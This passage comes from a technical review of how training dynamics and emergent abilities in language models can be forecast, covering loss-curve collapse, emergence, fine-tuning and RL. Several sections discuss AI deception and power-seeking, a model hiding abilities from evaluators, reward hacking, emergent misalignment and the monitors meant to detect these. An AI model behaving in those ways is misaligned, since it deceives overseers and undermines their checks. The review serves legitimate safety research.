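The rescaled curves agreed even more closely when the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training. For up to the last half of a run, the rescaled curves of different-sized models differed by less than the unscaled reducible losses of one model trained with different seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this "supercollapse".

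Supercollapse, in which scaled loss curves differ by less than the variation between seeds, follows from dividing each curve by its own final value. Suppose a lucky run has a reducible loss 3% below average at the halfway point and 2.5% below at the end. After the division, its halfway point is only about 0.5% below the others. The only noise left is what builds up between a given point and the end, and little builds up as the learning rate shrinks. Supercollapse describes the shape of the curve and doesn't let anyone predict a run's final loss more precisely than the variation between seeds.

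Scaling the settings badly breaks the collapse, and the shape of the whole curve is a more sensitive test for this than the final loss. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width instead of µP, the rescaled curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. For the chess models, they raised $\gamma$ from 1.02, the best value, to 1.2, which gave larger models too much data. The final losses got only slightly worse, but the larger models' curves shifted clearly downwards.

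The main limitation is that the transformers were small, with about 10 to 80 million parameters and only three layers. Most of the experiments varied only width, although a test with different depths gave similar results.

Collapse is also in some tension with the evidence on induction heads. With $\gamma=1.02$, a model eight times larger trains on about 8.3 times as many tokens. A transition at a fixed token count that comes 4% of the way through the small model's run would therefore come about 0.5% of the way through the large one's. If the transition made a visible bump in the loss, the two curves could not coincide there. Both findings can be true if the bump is small or comes very early, and the induction-head bump is both. Qiu and colleagues left out the first billion tokens when they fitted their power laws to the image models, because of early transients.

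### Predicting a large run

OpenAI made this kind of extrapolation famous with its 2023 report on GPT-4, whose final loss the company had predicted from far smaller runs. The closest published successor appears to be work by Bergsma and colleagues, who predict the whole loss curve and describe their methods openly.

They tested whether collapse survives when width, depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay all change together, as they do in real model families. It does if three things stay the same: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and a quantity they call the AdamW timescale. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay. At each step it shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient, so the effect of an old update fades after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Dividing by the total number of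 steps gives

$$\tau=\frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

for a batch of $B$ tokens and a run of $D$ tokens. It is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates.

Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the rescaled curve to models with 111 million parameters. It closely matched the curves of a model with 3.3 billion, which took about 1,000 times as much compute to train. They also used the curves to choose settings without finishing every run. When comparing values of weight decay, they could stop after 30% of training at 1.7 billion parameters, or 10% at 3.3 billion, and still pick a value almost as good as the best.

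They then trained a family called Celerity, with up to 3.9 billion parameters, and used collapse to monitor it. In one run the smoothed training loss rose suddenly after 90% of training. Comparing the curve with a smaller model's showed that the problem had begun at around 60%, when the run restarted on different hardware. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. The same comparison would reveal an unexpected transition if it was large enough to shift the total loss.

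The larger Celerity models departed from the curve when trained on 234 tokens per parameter. Late in training, their loss on the training text fell further than expected, perhaps because they were memorising some of it, while their loss on new text was as expected. The curves of Llama-2, an earlier family from Meta, don't collapse, but those models differed in their tokens per parameter and in $\tau$. A failure to collapse may therefore reflect the choice of settings rather than a change in how larger models learn.

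Bergsma and colleagues scored their predictions only on the last 80% of each run, because the start is noisy. For a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the excluded part is about 13 billion tokens, which includes the whole window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. This transition, the best known in language models, would therefore not have affected the score.

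A good fit to the loss curve also provides little information about what happens inside the network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the whole curve in a model with fixed features, which can't form new mechanisms. The formula adds three terms to the irreducible loss. One depends on model size, one falls as a power of training time, and one accounts for the noise from random batches. Training time here is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far. The same formula could fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. Those networks presumably did form new mechanisms, but the formula did not need a term for them to fit the total loss.

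### Instabilities that come with size

Several teams have reported that large training runs failed with settings that had worked for smaller models. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced two of these failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

In one type of training instability, attention scores grow out of control. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so it quadruples if both double in size. When the scores become very large, an attention head puts nearly all its attention on a single token, and training breaks down. Other researchers had already seen this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Without a fix, it appeared at lower learning rates in larger models. The fix used in the 22-billion-parameter model, which normalises queries and keys before multiplying them,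 worked just as well in small models.

In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, every run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 diverged. They then plotted this score against model size, fitted a curve, and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross the threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model and it diverged, with a largest score close to the predicted one.

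Unusually, the researchers made this forecast before the run, but it was relatively easy because they already knew what the failure looked like, which quantity to track and where the danger began. They also looked for problems that nobody had documented well. As models grew, their gradients shrank towards a small constant that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero, and below that level the updates become too small. Reducing the constant from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a high learning rate. Trends in internal measurements can therefore reveal a problem before it ruins a run, even one that nobody was looking for.

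µP did not prevent the instabilities. It kept the best learning rate steady across sizes, but models still needed the fix at high rates. Even with the fix, larger models lost more when the learning rate was wrong, and this sensitivity grew faster with depth than with width.

### The early slowdown

Another change with scale appears in healthy runs. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that language models improve quickly at first and then slow down rather abruptly. With both axes logarithmic, the loss curve looks like two straight lines joined by a bend. After the bend at step $t_d$ and loss $L_d$, the loss at step $T$ is approximately

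$$L_T\approx L_d\left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d}$$

They trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and added two OLMo models. The last column below follows from their values of $r_d$.

| Model | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Fall in loss per later doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.9% |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 1.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 2.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 3.6% |

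This is a transition in the broad sense, although learning slows instead of speeding up. It occurs at a similar step in models of every size. Larger models reach a lower loss before the bend in the loss curve and improve faster after it.

Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which an update that helps with some tokens hurts others. The change in the mean loss is

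$$|\Delta L|=M(1-D)$$

where $M$ is the average size of the change on a single token and $D$ is the share that cancels out. During the slowdown $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in the mean loss therefore shrank from 0.375 to 0.025, a factor of 15, and cancellation accounted for a factor of ten. There is less cancellation in larger models, perhaps because they have more directions in which an update can help many tokens at once.

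The different slopes don't contradict the collapse results, because collapse requires all the models to train on the same number of tokens per parameter. The figures imply that the models of up to 472 million parameters all trained for roughly similar numbers of steps, so the small ones saw many more tokens per parameter.

### When transfer fails

Several papers from 2026 report settings that did not transfer. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, a learning rate tuned under µP on a 12-layer network worked for wider networks of the same depth but not for a much deeper one. Tuning used small CIFAR images and the final training used ImageNet, a change µP was not designed to handle. The deeper network learned too little, and its test accuracy stalled mid-training before recovering as the learning rate fell. A badly transferred setting can thus produce a plateau followed by a late gain, which an observer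 could mistake for a transition caused by size.

Whether settings carry over also depends on the optimiser and the length of training. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) combines AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, and finds that one of the earlier rules for depth no longer carries the best learning rate from shallow networks to deep ones. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best peak learning rate stayed the same as models got wider but fell as runs got longer. The paper corrects for this with a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs half the peak rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which µTransfer helped mainly early in training unless developers also adjusted weight decay.

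Most of these cases involved a change that µP's theory does not cover, and a better rule often restored the transfer, so these cases are weak evidence that large networks learn differently. But researchers usually found the better rule only after the old one had failed, so a developer who changes model size, optimiser and dataset all at once can't be sure the current rules are complete.

### Why a perfect forecast of the loss can miss a jump

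Suppose a developer correctly predicts that a model's mean loss on 100,000 test tokens will be 2.000 nats at each of two successive checkpoints. Only one of those tokens requires a certain skill. The model learns that skill between the checkpoints, and its loss on that token falls from 5 nats to 0.5, so the probability it assigns to the correct answer rises from 0.7% to 61%. Its loss on each of the other 99,999 tokens rises by 0.000045 nats, which keeps the mean at 2.000 even though the model has learned the skill.

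A jump can go unnoticed without such exact cancellation, which would be a coincidence. If the other tokens stay the same, the mean falls by only 0.000045 nats. A forecast accurate to within 0.002 nats, a tenth of a percent, could miss more than 40 such jumps in the same interval. Zero-sum learning also makes large hidden changes ordinary. Mircea and colleagues found that the loss on a typical token was still changing about 20 times as much as the mean.

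Xia and colleagues found that models with equal loss behave alike on most tokens, so the total loss is still informative about common skills. But in the quantization model, each new skill accounts for a smaller share of the remaining loss than the last. To anticipate a rare skill, a developer would have to know beforehand which tokens depend on it and track the loss on those tokens.

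## Abilities that appear only above a certain size, and attempts to forecast them

A rare skill is even harder to anticipate if only large models acquire it, because small models then have at most a precursor of it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because the evidence is usually just one final score per model size.

### "More is different"

The general argument for expecting new abilities at scale comes from physics. Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that a change in quantity can produce qualitatively new phenomena. Steinhardt (2022) applied the idea to machine learning in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from greater scale, and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones.

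Steinhardt's four main examples, with his approximate dates, are the rise of machine learning once storage became cheap (1995), the rise of deep networks once computers became fast enough (2015), few-shot learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3 (2020), and grokking (2021). Few-shot learning means doing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. In the GPT-3 family, few-shot translation scores rose from about 5 to 25 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, between 100 million and 400 million parameters. Because the gaps between the four dates are shrinking, Steinhardt expects trends to break increasingly often, which would make extrapolating them a poor way to predict AI.

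He concedes that selection and recency may have biased his list. The list also mixes different kinds of change. Cheaper storage and faster computers changed what researchers could build, while grokking happens in a network of fixed size. Few-shot learning is the only ability on the list that appeared as models got larger, and even it has a precursor in small models. Induction heads form in two-layer networks, and according to Barez and colleagues, they can later turn into another type of head that comes to dominate few-shot learning.

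A commenter objected that Steinhardt had shown only that such transitions are hard to predict, not that philosophical reasoning is a better way to predict them. Steinhardt replied that he wanted a more even mix of philosophical reasoning and empirical trends. He thought machine learning researchers relied on trends for about 95% of their forecasting, and recommended something closer to half.

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted a more dangerous kind of jump, which he called a "sharp left turn". He expects some AI system to start working well far outside the conditions of its training, and its good behaviour to break down at the same time. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans still invented condoms. Quintin Pope replied that human progress sped up for a reason that does not apply to AI. He estimates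 that a brain makes over a billion learning updates per generation, and says nearly all of that learning was lost at death until culture let people pass it on. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so he sees no similar gain available from preserving it. He still thinks progress could speed up suddenly if AI systems improve their own training data or do AI research. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also describes human evolution as a poor analogy. Neither Soares's argument nor Pope's depends on how circuits form inside a network, so evidence about phase transitions in training can't settle their dispute.

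### Whether the metric creates the jump

The dispute over language models began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at certain model sizes. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets all $k$ tokens of an answer right with probability $p^k$. For an answer of ten tokens:

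| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

The left column rises in equal steps, but most of the visible gain comes in the last step. On a test with 200 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would get none right about 82% of the time, so it would seem to lack the ability entirely.

BIG-Bench is a large collection of tasks for language models. Its creators found seven tasks on which the usual scores began to rise sharply at some model size, while the log-likelihood of the right answers rose smoothly.

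But other jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a continuous score based on probabilities for the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and CommonsenseQA. Performance was still flat at first and then began to rise. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations.

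A smooth log-likelihood can also mislead in the other direction. In one of Wei and colleagues' comparisons, the log-probabilities of right and wrong multiple-choice answers both rose slowly until training compute passed about $10^{22}$ operations, and only then diverged. Both rose at first because larger models made less extreme predictions, so the rise for right answers was not evidence that the models could tell right from wrong. The gap between the two log-probabilities would have been a better measure. It is also continuous, but it opened up only at large scale.

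How performance changes with model size depends on the prompt as well as the metric. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a family of Google models, on hard BIG-Bench tasks. On the "Web of Lies" task, models of every size scored about 50%, the same as guessing. When the prompt got the models to reason step by step, accuracy rose smoothly with size, from about 45% to nearly 100%. A flat curve may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found a prompt that works.

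Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is most useful as a warning against inferring a sudden change inside the network from a sudden change in a score. It is less reassuring to someone who has to prepare for what the model can do because, as Snell and colleagues point out, the quantity that matters in practice is often discontinuous itself. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so a user who needs a working program gains nothing from a model that only gets closer to writing one.

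### Abilities that depend on the loss

Pretraining loss may predict these abilities better than model size does. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that certain abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whatever the model's size, even when measured with continuous metrics. Snell and colleagues saw the same dependence on loss in OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. At equal loss, models of different sizes did about equally well on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Xia and colleagues likewise found that models behave alike at equal perplexity.

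If an ability depends on a model's loss rather than its size, a small model could acquire it too, provided its loss can fall to the threshold. Often it can't, because part of the loss in the scaling law used earlier depends on the number of parameters and does not shrink with more data. If that part keeps a small model's loss above 2.4 nats, and an ability appears at 2.2, the model will never go through the transition, however long it trains.

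Steinhardt notes, from comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, that the size at which few-shot abilities appear varies with the training data, so no single threshold applies to all models. Loss is also hard to compare across different training data, because a model trained mostly on computer code and one trained on novels could have the same average loss but very different abilities. Within a single model family, though, loss makes comparisons much easier, and forecasters have used many checkpoints from one run in place of many models of different sizes.

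### Two outcomes at the same size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest another reason scores jump. Most plots of ability against model size use one training run at each size. If some runs learn a skill and others don't, such a plot can jump even when the chance of learning the skill rises gradually with size.

Suppose a failed run scores 5% and a successful one 95%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The average score climbs steadily, from 14% to 32, 50, 68 and 86%. But someone who trains one model at each size will see a single jump from 5% to 95% about 57% of the time, and it could come between any two neighbouring sizes. In most other cases the scores will go up and down.

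Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that learned to add. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained models from hundreds of seeds, varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As models grew, the most common accuracy jumped, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy also rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

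The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. So there was a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which a typical run succeeded. In principle, a forecaster could use that gap by looking for rare successes among small models. This would take many runs, because if only 2% succeed, it takes about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

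The results still formed two groups when the researchers measured each answer by its highest loss on any single token. This measure is continuous, so the grouping was not an effect of strict scoring.

They then tested real language models, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10% the scores split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 runs scored at about the level of guessing or better. The larger model reached that level consistently at 10%. For the smaller model at 10%, the loss on the answers also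 split into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group ($p<0.001$).

On MMLU, though, the models in the low group had mainly failed to learn the answer format. A model that never produces a valid choice scores zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. The split therefore reflects the ability to follow the format more than knowledge or reasoning. Resetting the last layers is also a limited substitute for independent training runs, since all 80 models share what the earlier layers had learned.

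Van der Wal and colleagues' repeated Pythia runs were more consistent, with gains on easier benchmarks starting at about the same step in every seed. The two results are compatible, because chance probably matters most when a model has barely enough capacity or data for a skill, and when the test goes beyond the training examples, as the 40-digit sums did. Frontier developers train very few models at full size, so they can't measure how much of a surprising result was luck. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have proposed that an ability probably depends on a distinct internal module if it arrives abruptly during training, appears suddenly as model size increases, and divides training runs with different seeds into distinct groups. The split would then be useful evidence about mechanism, but only for models cheap enough to train repeatedly.

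### A claimed reorganisation between 8 and 70 billion parameters

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes a stronger claim about novelty, that larger models structure their reasoning differently. The study used Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, two of Meta's open models, and collected more than 25,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning about law, science, maths and code. At each token, it recorded the final layer's activations, which trace a path as the model reasons.

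For law, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. The paths also became more alike, with their average alignment rising from 0.72 to 0.94. For science the number barely changed (237 and 235), and for maths it was 501 in both. In code, the larger model's activations formed more distinct clusters. Anderson describes these results as phase transitions that depend on the subject.

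Comparing two models can't show that a difference between them arose suddenly, because a property that changes by the same small amount with every doubling of size would give the same two measurements. The models also come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as in number of parameters. Li and colleagues found that the effective number of directions grows and shrinks within a single training run, so two models can differ in this number because one was trained for longer.

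The value 501 appears for law in the small model and for maths in both models, so the measurement may have reached a ceiling. If so, the unchanged value for maths is weak evidence of stability. The study also reports that the ratio of global to local dimension for law fell from about 10 to about 1, and that the local dimension was about 20 to 25 in every subject at both sizes. But 274 divided by 25 is about 11 rather than 1, so the figures are consistent only if the ratio uses a different measure of local dimension.

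The differences between the models may well be real, and a change in legal reasoning without one in scientific reasoning would be interesting. Researchers would need to measure several sizes from one model family trained on the same data, preferably with checkpoints, to call the change a transition. Without those measurements, the study is weak evidence that reasoning reorganises at some size between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

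### Forecasting from fine-tuned small models

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability will appear using only models that do not yet have it. They found that fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They measured how far fine-tuning shifts the point at which the ability appears, then extrapolated to models without fine-tuning.

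They describe performance as flat down to a certain loss and rising in a straight line below it:

$$\text{performance}=A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the level of guessing, $A$ is the slope, and $E$ is the loss at which the ability starts to appear. If every available model has a loss above $E$, all of them score $B$, and their scores don't reveal where $E$ is. Fine-tuning on $D$ examples raises $E$ until some of the models pass it. Snell and colleagues model the shift as

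$$E(D)=k(\log D)^\alpha+C$$

and fit $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the fine-tuned models' results. They then set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

As an example with invented values, suppose $k=0.05$, $\alpha=1$ and $C=1.75$, using natural logarithms. The ability then appears at a loss of about 2.10 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, about 1.98 with 100, and about 1.85 with a prompt containing eight examples and no fine-tuning. Someone whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could estimate that the loss must fall by about another 0.10 before the ability appears without fine-tuning.

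The method's predictions came within 0.1 nats of the true value, and often much closer, on all four benchmarks tested: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. In some cases the method worked with models that had used only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

This is probably the best published attempt to forecast emergence, but it covers only a fourfold increase in compute. Bergsma and colleagues predicted the shape of a loss curve across an increase of about 1,000 times. An error of 0.1 nats is also large relative to a fourfold range. If the loss is 2 nats and scales as compute to the power of −0.05, reducing it by 0.1 nats takes about 2.8 times as much compute, so an error of that size would cancel most of a fourfold lead.

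The tests also covered only four abilities, all of which larger open models had already acquired. They could therefore show whether the method correctly predicts when an ability will appear, but not whether it also predicts abilities that never appear. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, as a step towards predicting the abilities of future models. But the method always needs training examples, often several hundred. For a dangerous ability, somebody would have to write those examples, and fine-tuning on them could teach the model that ability.

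### Smooth signals for abrupt changes

The smooth curves from BIG-Bench led to a simpler proposal in 2022, which was to test language models for deception, power-seeking and awareness of their own situation by measuring the log-likelihood they assign to text that displays these behaviours. A steady rise with model size would give warning of a behaviour before any model showed it openly. After criticism, the proposal's author clarified that the trend might indicate whether a behaviour will appear, but not when.

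The dispute that followed was partly about what a smooth curve implies. One side thought it showed that the network was changing gradually and that only the score was abrupt. A critic cited the induction bump as proof that a nearly smooth curve can hide a sudden internal change. The reply was that the BIG-Bench researchers had measured accuracy and log-likelihood on the same questions. This seems right for the seven tasks, since averaging over unrelated text can't explain a difference between two measures of the same answers. The smooth curve could still be the sum of many small steps.

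The critic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that supporters had looked at smooth curves only for tasks on which accuracy jumped. If the curves rise just as smoothly for tasks on which accuracy stays at the level of guessing, no one can use them to tell whether an ability is about to appear. As a fair test, a defender of the proposal suggested hiding the large models' results from someone and asking them to predict the jumps from the small models' log-likelihoods and the scoring rules. Snell and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, though it uses fine-tuning instead of log-likelihoods.

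A rising log-likelihood may also reflect better writing in general. Suppose a small model gives a coherent reply one time in a thousand, and one in a thousand of those coherent replies is deceptive. A larger model is coherent one time in ten, and the same share of its coherent replies is deceptive. The log-likelihood of a deceptive reply is 4.6 nats higher for the larger model, although its coherent replies are no more likely to be deceptive. The trend is informative only after the trend for all coherent replies has been subtracted from it.

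Researchers can write down the correct answer to a maths problem and measure the probability a model assigns to it, but they may have no such text for the most worrying abilities. Nobody knows the exact sequence of actions by which a future model would hide its abilities from evaluators or break into the firmware of the chips it runs on. One commenter compared the proposal to measuring how likely a chimpanzee is to come up with algebra. The probability would be so small that its trend would give no useful warning of the arrival of humans. This objection doesn't rule out using the proposal for behaviours that people can describe and sample, such as telling a particular lie. But the proposal fails for an ability that consists of many unfamiliar steps, unless researchers can break it down into parts and test those.

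### Warning signs borrowed from physics

Another way to forecast a transition is to look for signs of instability instead of a particular ability. Suppose a system moves downhill on a free-energy curve $F$ while noise pushes it around. Near a minimum with curvature $F''$, both its recovery time after a push and the variance of its fluctuations are proportional to $1/F''$. If the minimum gradually flattens before a transition and the curvature falls from 1 to 0.01, recovery takes 100 times as long and the typical fluctuation becomes ten times as large. Ecologists and climate scientists use this "critical slowing down" to look for tipping points.

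Whether this method works depends on the type of transition. When a system switches between two separate minima, the one it occupies can stay equally steep until the switch, so there is no slowing down to detect. This is true of the Bayesian transitions described earlier, in which the posterior shifts from one region of weights to another as the amount of data grows. Slowing down would therefore not reliably warn of them, even if SGD followed the Bayesian posterior closely.

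A method described in a forum post adapts the idea to neural networks. It records the loss on a fixed set of test examples at successive training steps and computes the covariance matrix of those losses. A new skill affects many examples, so their losses should start to move together before the skill works. The proposed warning signal is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues. For four examples whose losses each have variance 1 and fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their variance is 0. If the four losses are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 3.

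The method takes little compute because it needs only the losses on the test examples. Its author reports that the signal appeared before known transitions in deep linear networks, grokking and the formation of induction heads, without tuning. But the author already knew when each transition happened, and concedes that the choice of test examples becomes critical in larger models. If none of the examples depends on the new skill, the signal can't detect it. The method requires less prior knowledge than a progress measure, which can be defined only after the mechanism has formed, but researchers still have to guess what kind of skill might appear.

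### Forecasts made before the result

Barez and colleagues judged that nearly all early-warning evidence is retrospective, and this applies to most of the work here, though their own survey contains some partial exceptions. Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast which training passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the large one. They argued that such a forecast should above all avoid misses, because a miss leads a developer to train a full-size model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities, where a miss could do far more harm. But memorisation is easier to specify in advance, since the test is whether the model reproduces the passage.

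In 2025 Jones and colleagues forecast rare harmful behaviour, such as helping with the synthesis of dangerous chemicals. They estimated how likely each query in a small sample was to draw out the behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate to up to 1,000 times as many queries. This helps a developer who has tested a model on thousands of queries and is about to release it to millions of users. But the method applies to a single finished model, so it doesn't predict the effects of a larger model or further training.

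Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking, a post-training failure in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Their predictor used diagnostics such as how far the model had drifted from its starting point. Given a case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it ranked the first higher 82% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Two experiments described earlier are clearer exceptions. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it, and Wortsman and colleagues predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge at a given learning rate before they trained it. But the first prediction concerned small networks doing arithmetic, and the second concerned a breakdown of training.

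Barez and colleagues' judgement still seems to hold for broad new abilities in large language models. There appears to be no published case in which researchers predicted the loss or model size at which a specific ability of this kind would appear, then trained the model to check. Snell and colleagues' method could now support such a test, at least for abilities that people can demonstrate in a few hundred examples. The test would have to include abilities that never appear as well as those that do. It would also need several runs with different random seeds at each size, where the budget allows, because a forecast that looks wrong after one run may have given the right probability.

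## Abrupt changes during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A frontier model's abilities no longer come only from pretraining. Developers also fine-tune models on examples of the behaviour they want, and they increasingly use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, went through 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3. Both fine-tuning and RL start from a network that already works, and RL gets a much sparser signal than pretraining, so the transitions seen in pretraining are an uncertain guide to what happens afterwards.

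### Fine-tuning as a small correction

In the two-weight network $f=ab$, the run that started close to its target barely changed the weights or the kernel. Fine-tuning may resemble that run, because a pretrained model often needs only a small correction. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* using RoBERTa-base, a masked language model closely related to BERT. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a kernel method that used the pretrained model's NTK, on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label.

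The kernel method did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 16 examples per label, it scored 88.3% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. But it scored 56.0% on sorting questions by type, against 80.3% for fine-tuning.

Different procedures can reach the same accuracy, so the researchers also checked whether the fine-tuned network stayed close to its linear approximation and whether its kernel stayed roughly fixed. Eight tasks consistently passed. But the thresholds were generous. The linear approximation had to achieve only half of fine-tuning's improvement, which leaves plenty of room for nonlinear learning.

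How well the kernel description worked depended heavily on the prompt. It worked best when the prompt turned the task into a blank that the model already knew how to fill, such as "great" or "terrible" after a review. The prompt for sorting questions, by contrast, was just a colon. Malladi and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning enters the kernel regime at infinite width if the pretrained model's error on the prompted task shrinks to zero as width grows. Larger models might therefore fine-tune more smoothly on tasks they can almost do already, but the theorem doesn't imply this for tasks unlike anything in pretraining.

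Later papers disagree about how general this is. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) and *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) report empirical support for the linear approximation in fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the approximation did not always hold in Malladi and colleagues' own experiments, and adds a penalty that keeps fine-tuning linear. On one news task, the kernel method succeeded but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour, probably because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large.

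### Sudden misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Turner and colleagues found that models learned the internal directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The change appeared in both the fine-tuned weights and the misalignment itself, and it recurred across model families and sizes. This evidence of recurrence comes from observing models during training rather than comparing finished models.

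Turner and colleagues used rank-1 LoRA, a method that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds only the product of two trainable vectors, $ba^\top$. The method itself could produce some of the abruptness. Let $G$ be the direction in which a change to $W$ lowers the loss fastest, and suppose it stays constant early in training. Then

$$\frac{db}{dt}=Ga,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=G^\top b$$

In the usual set-up, one vector starts at zero and the other at random. If $b$ starts at zero, the useful part of the product grows as $\tfrac12a_1^2\sinh(2\sigma t)$, where $a_1$ is the initial component of $a$ along the strongest direction of $G$ and $\sigma$ is the singular value for that direction. For a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions, $a_1^2$ is typically about 1/4,096. The useful part therefore starts tiny and soon grows exponentially, much as in the two-weight network. By this argument, harmless behaviours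 could also appear abruptly under rank-1 fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues do not rule this out, because they show that LoRA preserves the kernel only when its rank is high enough.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* calls such transitions an established phenomenon, which seems too strong unless they also appear under other fine-tuning methods. It also describes a possible warning sign, a peak in gradient size that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found well before behaviour changed. Gradients can peak for many reasons, so the sign's usefulness depends on how often it gives false alarms.

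A more specific monitor is the persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy. Barez and colleagues describe research in which personality changes during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along these vectors. Before fine-tuning starts, researchers can also use the vectors to flag training data likely to produce a trait. But they have to name the trait first, and identifying risky data is easier than predicting the step at which behaviour will change.

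### Why sparse rewards produce plateaus

In RL with verifiable rewards, a model typically gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of getting any reward in a batch of $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A common batch consists of 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of any reward in the batch |
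|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.8% |
| 0.0001 | 7.4% |
| 0.001 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |

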